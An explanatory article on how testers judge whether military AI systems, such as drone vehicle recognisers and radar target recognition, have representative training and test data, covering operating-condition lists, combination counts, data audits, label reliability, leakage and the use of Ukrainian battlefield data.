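# Assessing whether military AI systems are representative and fit for use: data audits, test-set design and red-teaming for coverage gaps

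## What representative, covered and fit for use mean

Armed forces now buy systems whose behaviour comes largely from data, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video or classifies radar returns. Before armed forces field such a system, testers have to judge whether its training and test data resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use it. They compare datasets with a description of those conditions, build test sets to cover the gaps they find, and look for failures that the tests missed. The problem is older than machine learning, and a rifle from the 1960s is a simple first example.

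The XM16E1 was an early US Army version of the M16. Its promoters had demonstrated the design with cartridges loaded with IMR 4475, a DuPont powder. According to the Department of the Army's *Ammunition Development Program* (1968), industry could not reliably get the specified bullet speed from large quantities of that powder without exceeding the pressure limit. In 1964 the Army therefore approved alternatives, including Olin Mathieson's "ball" powder, which has roughly spherical grains. Ball powder made the rifle fire faster. The specification allowed at most 850 rounds a minute, but some rifles approached 960 in the Army's trials of 1965 and 1966. Frankford Arsenal, an Army laboratory, then fired 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles and confirmed that ball powder increased both the rate of fire and the number of malfunctions.

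The Army was meanwhile letting Colt's, the manufacturer, run its acceptance tests with IMR powder only. Colt's officials had warned that more than half of the rifles would fail on rate of fire if the test used both powders. By September 1966 troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder, so at most about one in ten contained the powder used in the tests. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives published these findings in 1967, and the Department of the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) concurred with them.

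The panel found a similar fault in the tests' coverage of climate. Of about 250 tests of the rifle, two took place in the tropics, the only environment in which troops had used it in combat. The wider test programme therefore included some tropical firing, though in a far smaller share than the rifle would meet in use, whereas the acceptance tests left out ball powder entirely. Powder did not cause every jam, as chrome-plating the chamber later reduced failures to extract spent cases.

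### How a model learns, and what its score refers to

Engineers can inspect a rifle's mechanism and work out what a hotter powder will do to it, but they have much less to go on with a trained model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) says that data essentially determine how a machine-learning component behaves, as instructions do for a conventional program.

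Take a recogniser that flies on a small drone and names the vehicles in the camera image. Its developers collect some thousands of images, and people attach the right answer to each one: tank, truck, car. The developers then feed the images to a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. A training program compares each answer with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many passes the network names most of the images correctly. In symbols, if x_i is an image, u_i its label and h_θ the network with weights θ, the program looks for weights that make the average penalty small:

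(1/n) × Σ ℓ(h_θ(x_i), u_i)

Here ℓ is the penalty for one answer, and the sum includes only the n images in the collection. If every image was taken in summer, nothing in the procedure pushes the weights towards values that work in snow. They may still work there, but only a test on snow images can show whether they do.

A low penalty on the training images proves little by itself, because a large network can come close to memorising them. Developers therefore score the model on images it has not seen. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, distinguish the error on the training set from the error over everything the model could meet. Testers cannot compute this wider error from a fixed set of samples, but they can estimate it from fresh ones. The estimate holds only for the source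 of those samples. For example, a score of 96% on summer flights over one training range estimates the model's accuracy only for summer flights over that range.

More images of the same sort do not help with this. Suppose testers draw 1,000 images at random from one source and the recogniser gets 93.2% of them right. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 images it shrinks to about half a point, but if the source differs from the battlefield, the testers are only more certain of a figure that does not apply there. Brown and colleagues explain that a larger sample reduces the variance of the estimate, while reducing its bias takes a sample with the right diversity.

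### Right proportions and nothing missing

A dataset is representative when it contains conditions in about the same proportions as the system will meet in use. Its coverage is how many of the relevant conditions, and combinations of conditions, it contains at all. People often use "representative" for both, which makes it hard to tell which of two different repairs a dataset needs.

Suppose the recogniser is right 96% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in snow. Each of these two groups is a stratum, a part of the data that testers define by chosen conditions and score separately. The test set holds 95% clear images and 5% snow, so the overall score is

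0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 40 = 93.2%.

The unit that receives the system fights through a winter in which 40% of its encounters happen in snow:

0.60 × 96 + 0.40 × 40 = 73.6%.

The recogniser has not changed between the two lines, and neither stratum score was wrong. Nearly twenty points disappeared because the mixture changed.

This test set covers snow but isn't representative, because it contains the wrong proportion of snow. Testers who have kept a separate score for each stratum can correct the overall score by weighting each one by its stratum's expected share in the field. The Army's rifle testers instead pooled stoppages from 1,200 rounds in extreme heat, 3,000 in extreme cold and 20 in mud, and the review panel objected that they hadn't weighted the results by how often soldiers would face such conditions.

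Without the snow images, the testers would know only the 96% accuracy on the other images. If 40% of encounters will happen in snow, the field score is 57.6 plus 0.4 times an unknown accuracy, so it lies somewhere between 57.6% and 97.6%. Reweighting can't narrow that range. Someone has to collect snow images or produce a simulation good enough to stand in for them.

The opposite case, representativeness without coverage, is common in small samples. Suppose testers could draw 200 images at random from the coming campaign itself. The sample would contain frequent conditions in about the right proportions. But if one encounter in 500 involves a vehicle on a railway wagon, the chance that the sample contains none is 0.998 to the power of 200, or about 67%. The omission hardly affects the overall score, since a condition that rare can move it by at most 0.2 percentage points. Representativeness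 depends only on how frequent a condition is, however, and a rare condition can still be important. The omission matters a good deal if vehicles on wagons are the ones a commander most wants to find, or if the recogniser mistakes them for something else that the unit will shoot at.

"Representative" and "covered" apply to both training data and test data. A gap in the training data makes the system more likely to fail. If the test data have the same gap, testing will not reveal the failure before the system is in use.

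### The four datasets and the two kinds of testing

Developers typically gather one large collection of images and split it at random into training and test sets, so the sets usually share the same gaps. They also hold back perhaps 10 to 20% of the training images for checks during training. If the collection consists of 20,000 summer images, the model will not have trained on the held-back or test images, but those images will also lack snow.

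Partly for this reason, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of dataset. The manual governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems but currently excludes generative AI.

| Dataset | Purpose | Origin | Who works with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never a basis for judging operational performance | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers |
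| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning the settings that control learning | The same population as the training data | Developers |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Possibly the same population again | Developers and testers, who share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance, including under new conditions | Real data, synthetic data or both, with no item in common with the other three | Testers only |

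In the summer example, the recogniser could do well on the training, validation and test sets and still be useless in January. The independent test set can reveal this failure if the people who build it include snowy scenes. Keeping the set secret from the developer does not ensure that they will. If testers take the set from the same summer flights, it satisfies the rule against shared items but still leaves out winter conditions.

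The Department of Defense also wants the independent set to be "operationally representative" and yet to contain examples unlike the training data, to show how the system copes with change. These aims conflict, because every unusual image that testers add for coverage moves the proportions away from those expected in the field. If half the images in a test set showed snow, this recogniser would score 68% overall, which matches its expected performance in neither the summer nor the winter campaign. Testers can meet both aims with one set only if they score the strata separately and weight the scores afterwards.

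These datasets serve two kinds of testing, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the US Air Force. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building a system, and checks whether it meets its technical specifications and contract requirements. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish the mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. The Department of Defense has guidance on both, in its manual on operational testing and the later *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

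For the drone recogniser, a developmental test might check whether it names 90% of vehicles correctly on a fixed set of images. An operational test would give it to an ordinary drone crew in bad weather, with a poor radio link, and check whether they find the column in time. A system can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a crew that knows the recogniser is poor in snow may ignore it there and do well enough by eye.

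### Whether anyone can show that a dataset is representative

A statistical objection to all this is that testers of a military system cannot demonstrate that a sample is representative. To show that a sample mirrors a population, they would need to know the population, or at least be able to draw from it at random. A polling firm can compare the ages in its sample with a census. Military testers have no census, and they cannot sample from encounters that have not happened yet, in a war that may never take place, against an enemy who will choose many of the conditions.

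The objection is largely right. Brown and colleagues concede most of it in their advice to defence evaluators. They say that the true distribution is often unknown, that contested settings limit what anyone can find out about it, and that the bias from a poor estimate is hard to quantify. Some parts of the population are easier to estimate than others. Weather services keep long records, so testers can estimate how many January days bring snow to a given valley, but they have no archive from which to estimate the share of enemy vehicles that will be moving on those days.

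Testers can make the claim conditional and then check how much the condition matters. With the scores above, overall accuracy in percent is 96 − 56s, where s is the share of encounters in snow. If the requirement is 90%, the recogniser meets it as long as snow accounts for less than about 10.7% of encounters. A commander who cannot say whether the share will be 25% or 45% can still say with some confidence that it will exceed 11%, which is enough to reject the system for that winter. The decision still depends on a forecast, but the forecast is stated explicitly, so others can dispute it.

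Part of the objection does not apply to coverage, because anyone with a written list of conditions can check whether a dataset contains each of them without guessing proportions. But the result depends on the list. The National Academies treat it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data, so even a dataset that contains every listed condition will omit some that occur in deployment.

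Fitness for use is narrower than representativeness or coverage. A system is fit for use when testers have shown that it performs well enough for a stated task, in stated conditions, with stated users. If any of the three is missing, the claim can't be checked. The same recogniser might be fit to help an analyst sort desert footage for later review but unfit to cue a weapon in the same desert, because 96% accuracy means one error in 25, which may be acceptable for sorting footage but not for cueing a weapon. It is probably unfit for both tasks in the winter campaign.

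The rifle's later history shows how specific such a claim has to be. In December 1966 a new buffer, the part that absorbs the mechanism's recoil, went into production and reduced the high rate of fire that ball powder caused. Colt's then tested almost entirely with ball powder, as it should have done earlier. In January 1968 evaluators took the modified rifle to Panama and found that a newer IMR powder, from the same family as the powder with which the old rifles had passed their tests, now contributed to malfunctions. In one such fault, the bolt failed to stay back after the last round. The Department of the Army attributed this to the lower energy that IMR powder gave a rifle with the new buffer.

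## Listing the conditions a system has to work in

A claim that a system is fit for use has to include the conditions it applies to. Testers must list these conditions, as factors and values, before they can check a dataset against them. A factor is anything that varies between encounters and may change how well the system works, such as the weather. Its values are the settings it can take, such as clear, rain and snow.

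The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out a procedure in which testers break the mission down until they know what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. They then write down every input that could matter and every output they will measure. If the drone crew's mission is to search a valley for an enemy column and report which vehicles are in it, the inputs for the search would include flying height, camera angle, season and ground. Those for the column would include the vehicles and whatever their crews do to hide them. Those for the report would include who is watching the screen and how well they know the recogniser.

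A list of operating conditions grows quickly. The Department of Defense names ten factors for weather alone, from air pressure to sun angle. It adds terrain, background clutter such as pedestrians and wildlife, the adversary's possible actions, and friendly forces. It puts the number of possible combinations in the range of billions to trillions. Thirty factors with only two values each would give just over a billion.

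### Who supplies the list

Testers seldom know all of this. The units that will operate the system describe how they expect to use it, and large US programmes record this in a document called the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for those programmes, calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of that profile, and for some systems beyond normal limits. Information about the enemy can come from threat reports, which the Defense Acquisition University lists among the documents that closely overseen programmes must submit. The Defense Intelligence Agency or another part of the department validates these reports.

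Planning scenarios, which describe wars the armed forces might have to fight, tie these conditions to a place and an opponent. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense wants testers to base the independent test set on existing scenarios, so they don't have to invent a convenient one. An evaluation centre can then turn the list of conditions into a physical experiment. COMPASE, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's centre for this work, determines the operating conditions when it designs an experiment and lays out the target scene to match.

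Written documents will miss some of the conditions that matter. A threat report may show that an enemy owns camouflage nets, but a drone crew is more likely to know that the enemy's gunners park against barn walls at noon. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices talk to testers and operators early and keep doing so, because ideas about the mission change while engineers are still building the system.

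### Six factors for the drone recogniser

A short list is enough to show how the later methods work.

| Factor | Values | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type (8) | Tank, infantry fighting vehicle, armoured personnel carrier, self-propelled gun, rocket launcher, air-defence vehicle, military truck, civilian car | Threat reports; operators for the civilian car |
| Ground cover (4) | Grass, bare soil, woodland, paving | Planning scenario |
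| Light (3) | Day, twilight, night | Mission profile |
| Weather (3) | Clear, rain, snow | Weather records for the area in the scenario |
| Viewing angle (4) | Under 30°, 30–45°, 45–60° and over 60° below the horizontal | Drone crews |
| Concealment (4) | None, camouflage net, cut branches, partly behind an obstacle | Threat reports and drone crews |

This list leaves out users because it describes images, and a crew's training doesn't alter an image. Testers would add crew experience and workload as factors in an operational test, where crews use the system.

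Even simple values need definitions. Falling snow blurs a picture, while snow on the ground changes the background. Here "snow" includes both. This keeps the list short, but a dataset with many snow-covered fields and no snowfall will still count as containing snow.

Viewing angle is harder because it varies continuously, so testers have to divide it into bins. They can then count the images in each bin, but they have to assume that results from one part of a bin hold in the rest. That assumption is shaky for machine learning. The Department of Defense warns that comprehensive testing of a large space is feasible only if testers can interpolate between test points, and that learned systems often respond chaotically to small changes in input. If a bin includes both 31 and 44 degrees but all its images were taken at 31, it will be counted as covered even though nobody has tested the system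 at 44.

Narrower bins reduce the problem but add work, since eight angle bins instead of four would double the number of full combinations. The edges are best placed where something physical changes, such as where the camera loses sight of a vehicle's wheels. Testers should also record the measured angle alongside the bin, so they can redraw the edges later. In *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a US Air Force thesis, Higdon (2001) similarly argued for describing images in detail, because coarse descriptions leave the effects of uncontrolled factors mixed with random noise.

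### Counting the combinations

A full combination takes one value from every factor, for example a tank on grass, by day, in clear weather, seen from under 30 degrees and without concealment. The example has

8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 4,608

of them. Few test programmes could collect them all, so testers also count smaller value combinations. A pair joins values of two different factors, such as snow and a steep viewing angle. To count the pairs, they multiply the numbers of values for every two factors and add up the results. Vehicle type has 8 values and the other five factors have 18 between them, which gives 144 pairs. The remaining factors give another 129 among themselves, for a total of 273. The same procedure with three factors at a time gives 1,492 triples. These are much easier to collect than the full combinations, since each image contains 15 pairs and 20 triples at once.

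Now suppose the drone can carry either a daylight camera or a thermal one. This seventh factor has two values, so it doubles the number of full combinations to 9,216. The numbers of pairs and triples grow more slowly, to 325 and 2,038.

Some of the new combinations are useless. If crews never fly the daylight camera at night, testers can strike out that pair and everything that contains it:

| | Six factors | With camera type | After removing the daylight camera at night |
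|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 273 | 325 | 324 |
| Triples | 1,492 | 2,038 | 2,015 |
| Full combinations | 4,608 | 9,216 | 7,680 |

Forbidding one pair removes a sixth of the full combinations. That reduction makes the step attractive, but it is risky because no later check will cover a combination that testers have removed. Crews might well use the daylight camera at night over a burning town, for example. Testers should therefore remove only what can't happen and keep what seems unlikely. A civilian car under a camouflage net is unlikely, but an enemy who knows what the recogniser was trained on may have a reason to put one there. The running example uses a single camera that works by day and night, and treats all 4,608 combinations as possible.

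### Standard and extended operating conditions

Engineers working on radar target recognition have organised their tests around such lists since at least the 1990s. Their field is automatic target recognition (ATR), the use of software to detect or classify military objects in sensor data. Much of it relies on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground by day or night and in any weather. ATR engineers call conditions close to those in the training data "standard operating conditions" and departures from them "extended operating conditions".

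The distinction became prominent in MSTAR, a US programme of the 1990s that produced a widely used set of radar images of vehicles. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explained that a recogniser that compares new images with stored measurements can handle only the situations those measurements cover. The programme worked instead on recognisers that predict a vehicle's radar image from a model, which engineers can adjust to a new situation without retraining.

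Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, sorted the conditions in the public MSTAR images into target, sensing and environment. Their target list distinguishes types and versions of vehicle, and individual vehicles of one type by serial number. It also covers extra fuel barrels, reactive armour, turned turrets and open hatches.

They then arranged the images into ten "missions". The suggested training set is deliberately narrow, with 72 images of one T-72 tank, viewed at an angle of 17 degrees below the horizontal, and 72 images of the plainest background. The first mission is similar, with ordinary T-72s and backgrounds such as grass fields and forest canopy. The tenth has several types of combat vehicle among small buildings, with trucks and a bulldozer present to confuse the recogniser. Two of the missions in between differ only in the share of images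 that contain targets, which is 60% in one and 30% in the other. These two test representativeness, while most of the others introduce something new.

A standard baseline lets testers measure how much a given change reduces accuracy. It also encourages them to change only one factor at a time, which Higdon found to be the usual practice in evaluations of target recognition. Such tests can't show how camouflage affects recognition of a vehicle that is also parked behind an earth bank. In the running example, the baseline and every single-factor change from it make 21 conditions, which cover 115 of the 273 pairs of factor values. The other 158 pairs, in which both values differ from the baseline, are never tested.

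Collected data can have the same defect by accident. Wise and colleagues limited their missions to viewing angles of 15 to 17 degrees and found that this excluded every turned turret and open hatch, because the collectors had photographed those only from steeper angles. Separate lists of angles and hatch positions would have shown both factors as present without revealing that the combination was missing.

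"Standard" is also a relative term. For a recogniser trained only on snow, sunshine is an extended condition, and researchers have separated standard from extended conditions in dozens of ways on the same MSTAR images. The difference can also be a matter of degree. *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance* (Stephens, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments on discrepancies in the direction and steepness of the radar's view.

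These lists have grown longer, mostly by adding factors that a collector can control. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene and two radar bands, whereas MSTAR covered ten types on grass in one band. The paper compares the two datasets on angles, resolution and scenes, but not on camouflage, decoys or jamming. Yet *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts electronic jamming among the disturbances that a usable recogniser must withstand, and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* names camouflage and deception as obstacles that no single sensor overcomes for all targets. Data on enemy behaviour is harder to collect than data on viewing angles, because it requires someone to play the enemy well.

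### The operational design domain

Engineers of civilian systems use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is intended to work. For a self-driving car, these might be dry motorways by day. Outside those conditions, the car should hand over to the driver or stop.

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, by Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), who work in the rail, aircraft and car industries, requires developers to define this domain, name the variables that describe it, and make the training and test data traceable to it. Training data may depart from the proportions expected in operation, for instance by including a larger share of landings and take-offs than in ordinary flying, but the data used to estimate performance in operation must match them.

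The radar engineers start from the training data and test in conditions increasingly unlike it to see where performance drops. Developers who use a design domain start from the permitted uses and ask what data would support them. An army needs a design domain to tell a unit where it may use the recogniser, and tests like the radar engineers' to warn the unit what will happen outside those limits.

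Such a limit works only if somebody can tell when the system has crossed it. Cappi and colleagues ask users to keep enough data to check this. A drone can measure the light and its own camera angle, and the crew can see that it is snowing. Neither can reliably check for concealment, since a good camouflage net leaves no apparent vehicle in the image. Unlike an airline, a military user also faces an opponent who gains when the system leaves its design domain.

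Soldiers also deliberately use systems outside these limits. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. It expects autonomous systems to be used beyond their original limits too. For example, a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite in a minor conflict may have to fly in a major one where the enemy blocks the signal. A list of conditions that was complete when testers approved it can therefore become out of date when a commander finds a new use for the system.

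### What the list leaves out

All later measures in an audit are based on this list, so they miss any condition it leaves out. The drone recogniser's list omits smoke, mud, battle damage and decoys, so a dataset covering all 4,608 combinations would count as complete even if none of its images showed smoke.

Asking experts is the easiest way to find omissions before a system enters service, and a checklist from another field can help. Cappi and colleagues' checklist for images includes the distance to the object, the number of pixels it fills and the sensor's settings. The drone example lists none of these, so a few minutes with the checklist would yield three conditions to consider adding. But the checklist is meant for civil uses and omits decoys and jamming. Experts can also miss conditions, because they name only those they have met or can imagine, which often come from the last war.

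Incident reports can add conditions that nobody imagined. The Department of Defense requires test teams to record problems for use in planning later tests, and to document any unexpected behaviour. It also wants the independent test set to become more comprehensive over time. But incident reports are biased towards visible errors. A crew will notice if the recogniser calls a tractor a tank, but may not know it missed a hidden gun until the gun fires. Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them, as with the warning from Colt's about ball powder.

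Images from the field show the conditions crews meet, including those too ordinary for an incident report. Wise and colleagues modelled an arrangement in which human analysts review each image after the recogniser and send back the right answer. They acknowledged that their first version unrealistically assumed the analysts made no mistakes. A vehicle hidden well enough to fool both the recogniser and the analyst would be recorded as empty ground. Field images also arrive only after the system has been fielded, too late to inform the first decision to use the system.

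It is hard to say how well these methods work, because nobody knows how many conditions were missing to begin with. Testers can at least check whether the list's factors could describe each old incident from exercises or an earlier system. If a quarter of the incidents involved smoke or dust, the six factors are plainly inadequate. Even if the factors describe every past incident, a new enemy may cause different failures. Adding a factor late also creates extra work. If testers add smoke after the developers have collected 20,000 images, someone has to go back through them and record which ones show it.

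## Where military data come from and what they leave out

Once testers have a list of conditions, they can often predict some of the gaps in the data before opening a file, because every way of collecting military images favours some conditions over others.

Test ranges give the most reliable labels because engineers park a known vehicle at a surveyed spot and fly past at planned heights and angles. But a range usually has only a few vehicles, one landscape and nobody with a real need to hide. Exercises add crews who move about, camouflage their vehicles and make mistakes. But the "enemy" is generally another unit of the same army, with the same equipment and habits, and organisers keep civilians out of the training area for safety.

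Surveillance archives contain footage of ordinary civilian life, often years of it. The cameras covered whatever analysts had questions about at the time, so an archive from a counter-insurgency campaign will show many pickups and few tank columns. Often nobody has confirmed what the vehicles in the footage were. When enemy vehicles are captured, engineers can confirm what they are and photograph them from every side. But the engineers may have only one damaged example with a cold engine, and a running vehicle would look different to a thermal camera.

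Commercial satellites cover places no drone can reach, but mostly from steep angles, and cloud blocks their optical cameras. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a seven-metre tank hull spans about 23 pixels, which may be too few to distinguish the tank from a similar vehicle.

Combat drone video shows the real enemy using real concealment, but the fighting also creates gaps in the data. Crews fly where they expect targets and when the weather allows, jamming can cut a recording short, and a vehicle that nobody spotted gets no label. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also describes the harsh and adversarial nature of conflict as an obstacle to collecting data. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR report, concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in use as they did in testing.

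Combining sources can fill these gaps. But if every tank image comes from a test range and every civilian car image from an archive, a network can tell the two apart by picture quality alone. Auditors should therefore count the vehicle types in each source separately.

### Combat data from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced a huge amount of drone video, and the Ukrainian government now lets companies train models on it. Allies had sought access because models need such data to learn how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) dates the decision to March 2026.

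The main platform is Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that it holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, began with visual and thermal images of enemy drones collected by service members. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* names the US company Palantir as its technology partner. Hubina (2026), in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, reported that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by June.

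Companies that apply to Avengers Labs must have no Russian ties among their owners or managers, no business in Russia or occupied territory, and no sanctions against them. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to secure access. According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. The British defence ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

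These precautions are reasonable, but they can make an audit harder. Anonymising may remove the place, unit or flight number that would show whether two frames came from the same flight. A delay makes the data older. The UK government said in June 2025 that drone technology was evolving every six weeks on average, so a three-month delay would leave the newest drone images about two rounds of changes behind. Tanks change more slowly, although a crew can weld on a new screen in a day.

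The choice of footage can also leave gaps. The Ukrainian ministry says it keeps adding data with "practical value in combat conditions". That rule is sensible for an army at war, but it may exclude footage of empty roads and civilian traffic. The ministry's list of targets includes no civilian class. The dataset may still have one, so a buyer should ask whether it does.

The ministry also reports that a system trained on these data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how often the system marks something harmless as a target. It also does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed. Suppose 100 vehicles are present, reviewers find 80 of them in the video, and the system finds 56 of those 80. The reviewers would report a detection rate of 70%. If the system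 found only two of the 20 vehicles the reviewers overlooked, its true detection rate would be 58%.

A buyer far from Ukraine also has to check whether the data suit a different task. Britain is considering them for target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*), but the first trial is of a system that uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to protect British bases from intruders, including protesters (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). Protesters are presumably rare on the Ukrainian front, so success there would be weak evidence that the system can distinguish a protester from a saboteur or a dog walker.

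### Auditing the records step by step

Before anyone runs the model, a documentary audit examines where the data came from and how people labelled them. Suppose the developers of the drone recogniser hand over 20,000 frames, 50 from each of 400 flights.

The auditors start with provenance, the record of where each frame came from and what has happened to it since. They pick a few hundred frames at random and trace each one back to the original recording, noting the camera, the unit and any cropping or compression. If they cannot trace a frame, they should treat its recorded conditions as unknown.

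The auditors then plot the frames by date. A collection "from May to April" may contain a few winter frames and thousands from one week in July. They need the date of filming, because the date on a file is often the date someone copied it.

The next step is to check the recorded collection conditions, some of which can be compared with outside records, such as weather reports for the place and hour. Blank entries need particular care. If the data-entry form had "clear" as its default weather, every entry that a crew skipped will be recorded as clear, whatever the actual weather.

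Labelling rules can also create gaps. Annotators need to know whether a gun barrel sticking out of a net counts as a vehicle, and whether they may consult the rest of the video. A common instruction is to skip anything doubtful. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the images, and the recogniser correctly names 96% of the 900 clear ones but only half of the 100 doubtful ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 91.4%, but the developers would report 96% if the annotators had skipped the doubtful ones.

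To find out how reliable the labels are, auditors ask two people to label the same frames independently. Suppose each sorts 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian:

| | Second annotator: military | Second annotator: civilian |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: military | 900 | 30 |
| First annotator: civilian | 30 | 40 |

They agree on 94%, which sounds good. But each of them calls 93% of the vehicles military, so two people who guessed in those proportions would agree about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

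κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table also shows that the annotators disagreed about which vehicles were civilian. Of the 100 vehicles that at least one annotator called civilian, both did so for only 40. A test score for civilian vehicles would therefore depend heavily on whose labels the testers used.

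Two annotators with the same training may both mistake a decoy for a tank, so their agreement does not prove that a label is correct. Auditors can estimate how often such errors occur by mixing in test-range images whose contents they know, without telling the annotators which images these are.

### Duplicates and leakage

Copies make a dataset look larger than it is. A program can find identical files quickly, but the same clip may appear cropped, recompressed or with a news channel's logo on it. Finding those altered copies requires software that compares the pictures themselves.

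Video produces many nearly identical frames. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI* describes the Ukrainian collection as millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights. If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would supply 100 on average, and many would show the same vehicle from almost the same position.

This inflates the apparent precision of a test. An earlier example had 1,000 randomly drawn images, a score of 93.2% and a margin of error of 1.6 points. Now suppose the 1,000 frames come from 20 flights, with 50 frames from each. The number of independent images to which they are equivalent is roughly

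n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames and m the number per flight. The last term, ρ, expresses how alike the results within one flight are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if the recogniser gets each flight's frames all right or all wrong. With ρ at 0.3, the 1,000 frames are worth about 64, and the margin of error grows to about 6 points.

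Near-copies do more damage when they appear in both the training and test data. This is called leakage, because information about the test reaches the model during training. Suppose developers randomly assign 80% of all frames to training. With only five frames per flight, a given test frame has a 0.16% chance (0.2 to the power of 4) of having no other frame from its flight in the training set. With 50 frames per flight, the chance is practically zero. The network can then score well on the test by remembering a particular tank in a particular field.

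The US Department of Defense requires that an independent test set share no item with the training data, but near-identical images can still end up in both, because two frames a fraction of a second apart count as separate items. Developers should put each whole flight into one set or the other. If several crews filmed a vehicle that stood in the same place for a week, all those flights should go in the same set. Anonymised data may no longer contain the details needed to group flights this way.

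### What a data card can and cannot record

Auditors and developers can summarise these findings in a data card, a short document kept with the dataset. Part of the card for the drone recogniser might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 20,000 frames from 400 flights by two drone units | Both units may have filmed the same valley |
| Dates | May 2025 to April 2026 | Most frames may come from one month |
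| Weather | 95% clear, 5% snow, no rain | All the snow frames may show the same few vehicles |
| Labels | Two annotators, kappa 0.54 | Both may have accepted the same decoys |
| Exclusions | Doubtful objects left out | Many of these may have been camouflaged vehicles |
| Split | By flight | One parked vehicle may appear in several flights |

The card is still useful because it shows at once that the data contain no rain, and a reader who sees the line on exclusions knows to distrust a high score. But the totals don't show how conditions combine, and a card can only contain what its compilers knew and chose to write down. A unit that wants to know whether the data include vehicles under cut branches in snow has to check the frame-by-frame records.

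Buyers may not get those records. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) consulted government officials, engineers and other experts for its report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. Some of the officials said they would never buy a system whose training data they could not see. SIPRI doubts that all governments take this view, and points out that companies guard their data as trade secrets. Many military systems are also built on large general-purpose models that private companies trained, so even the supplier of the finished product may not know what data went into it.

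### How datasets record civilians and protected sites

The recogniser's list of vehicle types has seven military classes and one civilian class, the car. Annotators would have to label an ambulance or a tractor as a car or a military truck, or leave it out. The problem is worse in a dataset whose only label for people is "infantry". Training normally treats anything unlabelled as background, so if annotators leave farmers unlabelled, the network is trained to ignore people who look like them. If the images contain no farmers at all, the network may well classify a farmer as a soldier, the closest thing it has learned.

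SIPRI's report centres on the same two errors, mistaking a protected person for a target and failing to detect the person at all. Its evidence comes from published literature, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. This evidence can show how such errors could arise, but not how common they are.

Mistaken identity is most likely when fighters wear no uniform and developers rely on behaviour to identify them. Men carrying rifles in a group may be hunting or celebrating a wedding. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system that counts prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A person with a sensory or intellectual impairment may not respond to a warning, or may shout, and a system trained on few examples of such behaviour could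 class it as hostile.

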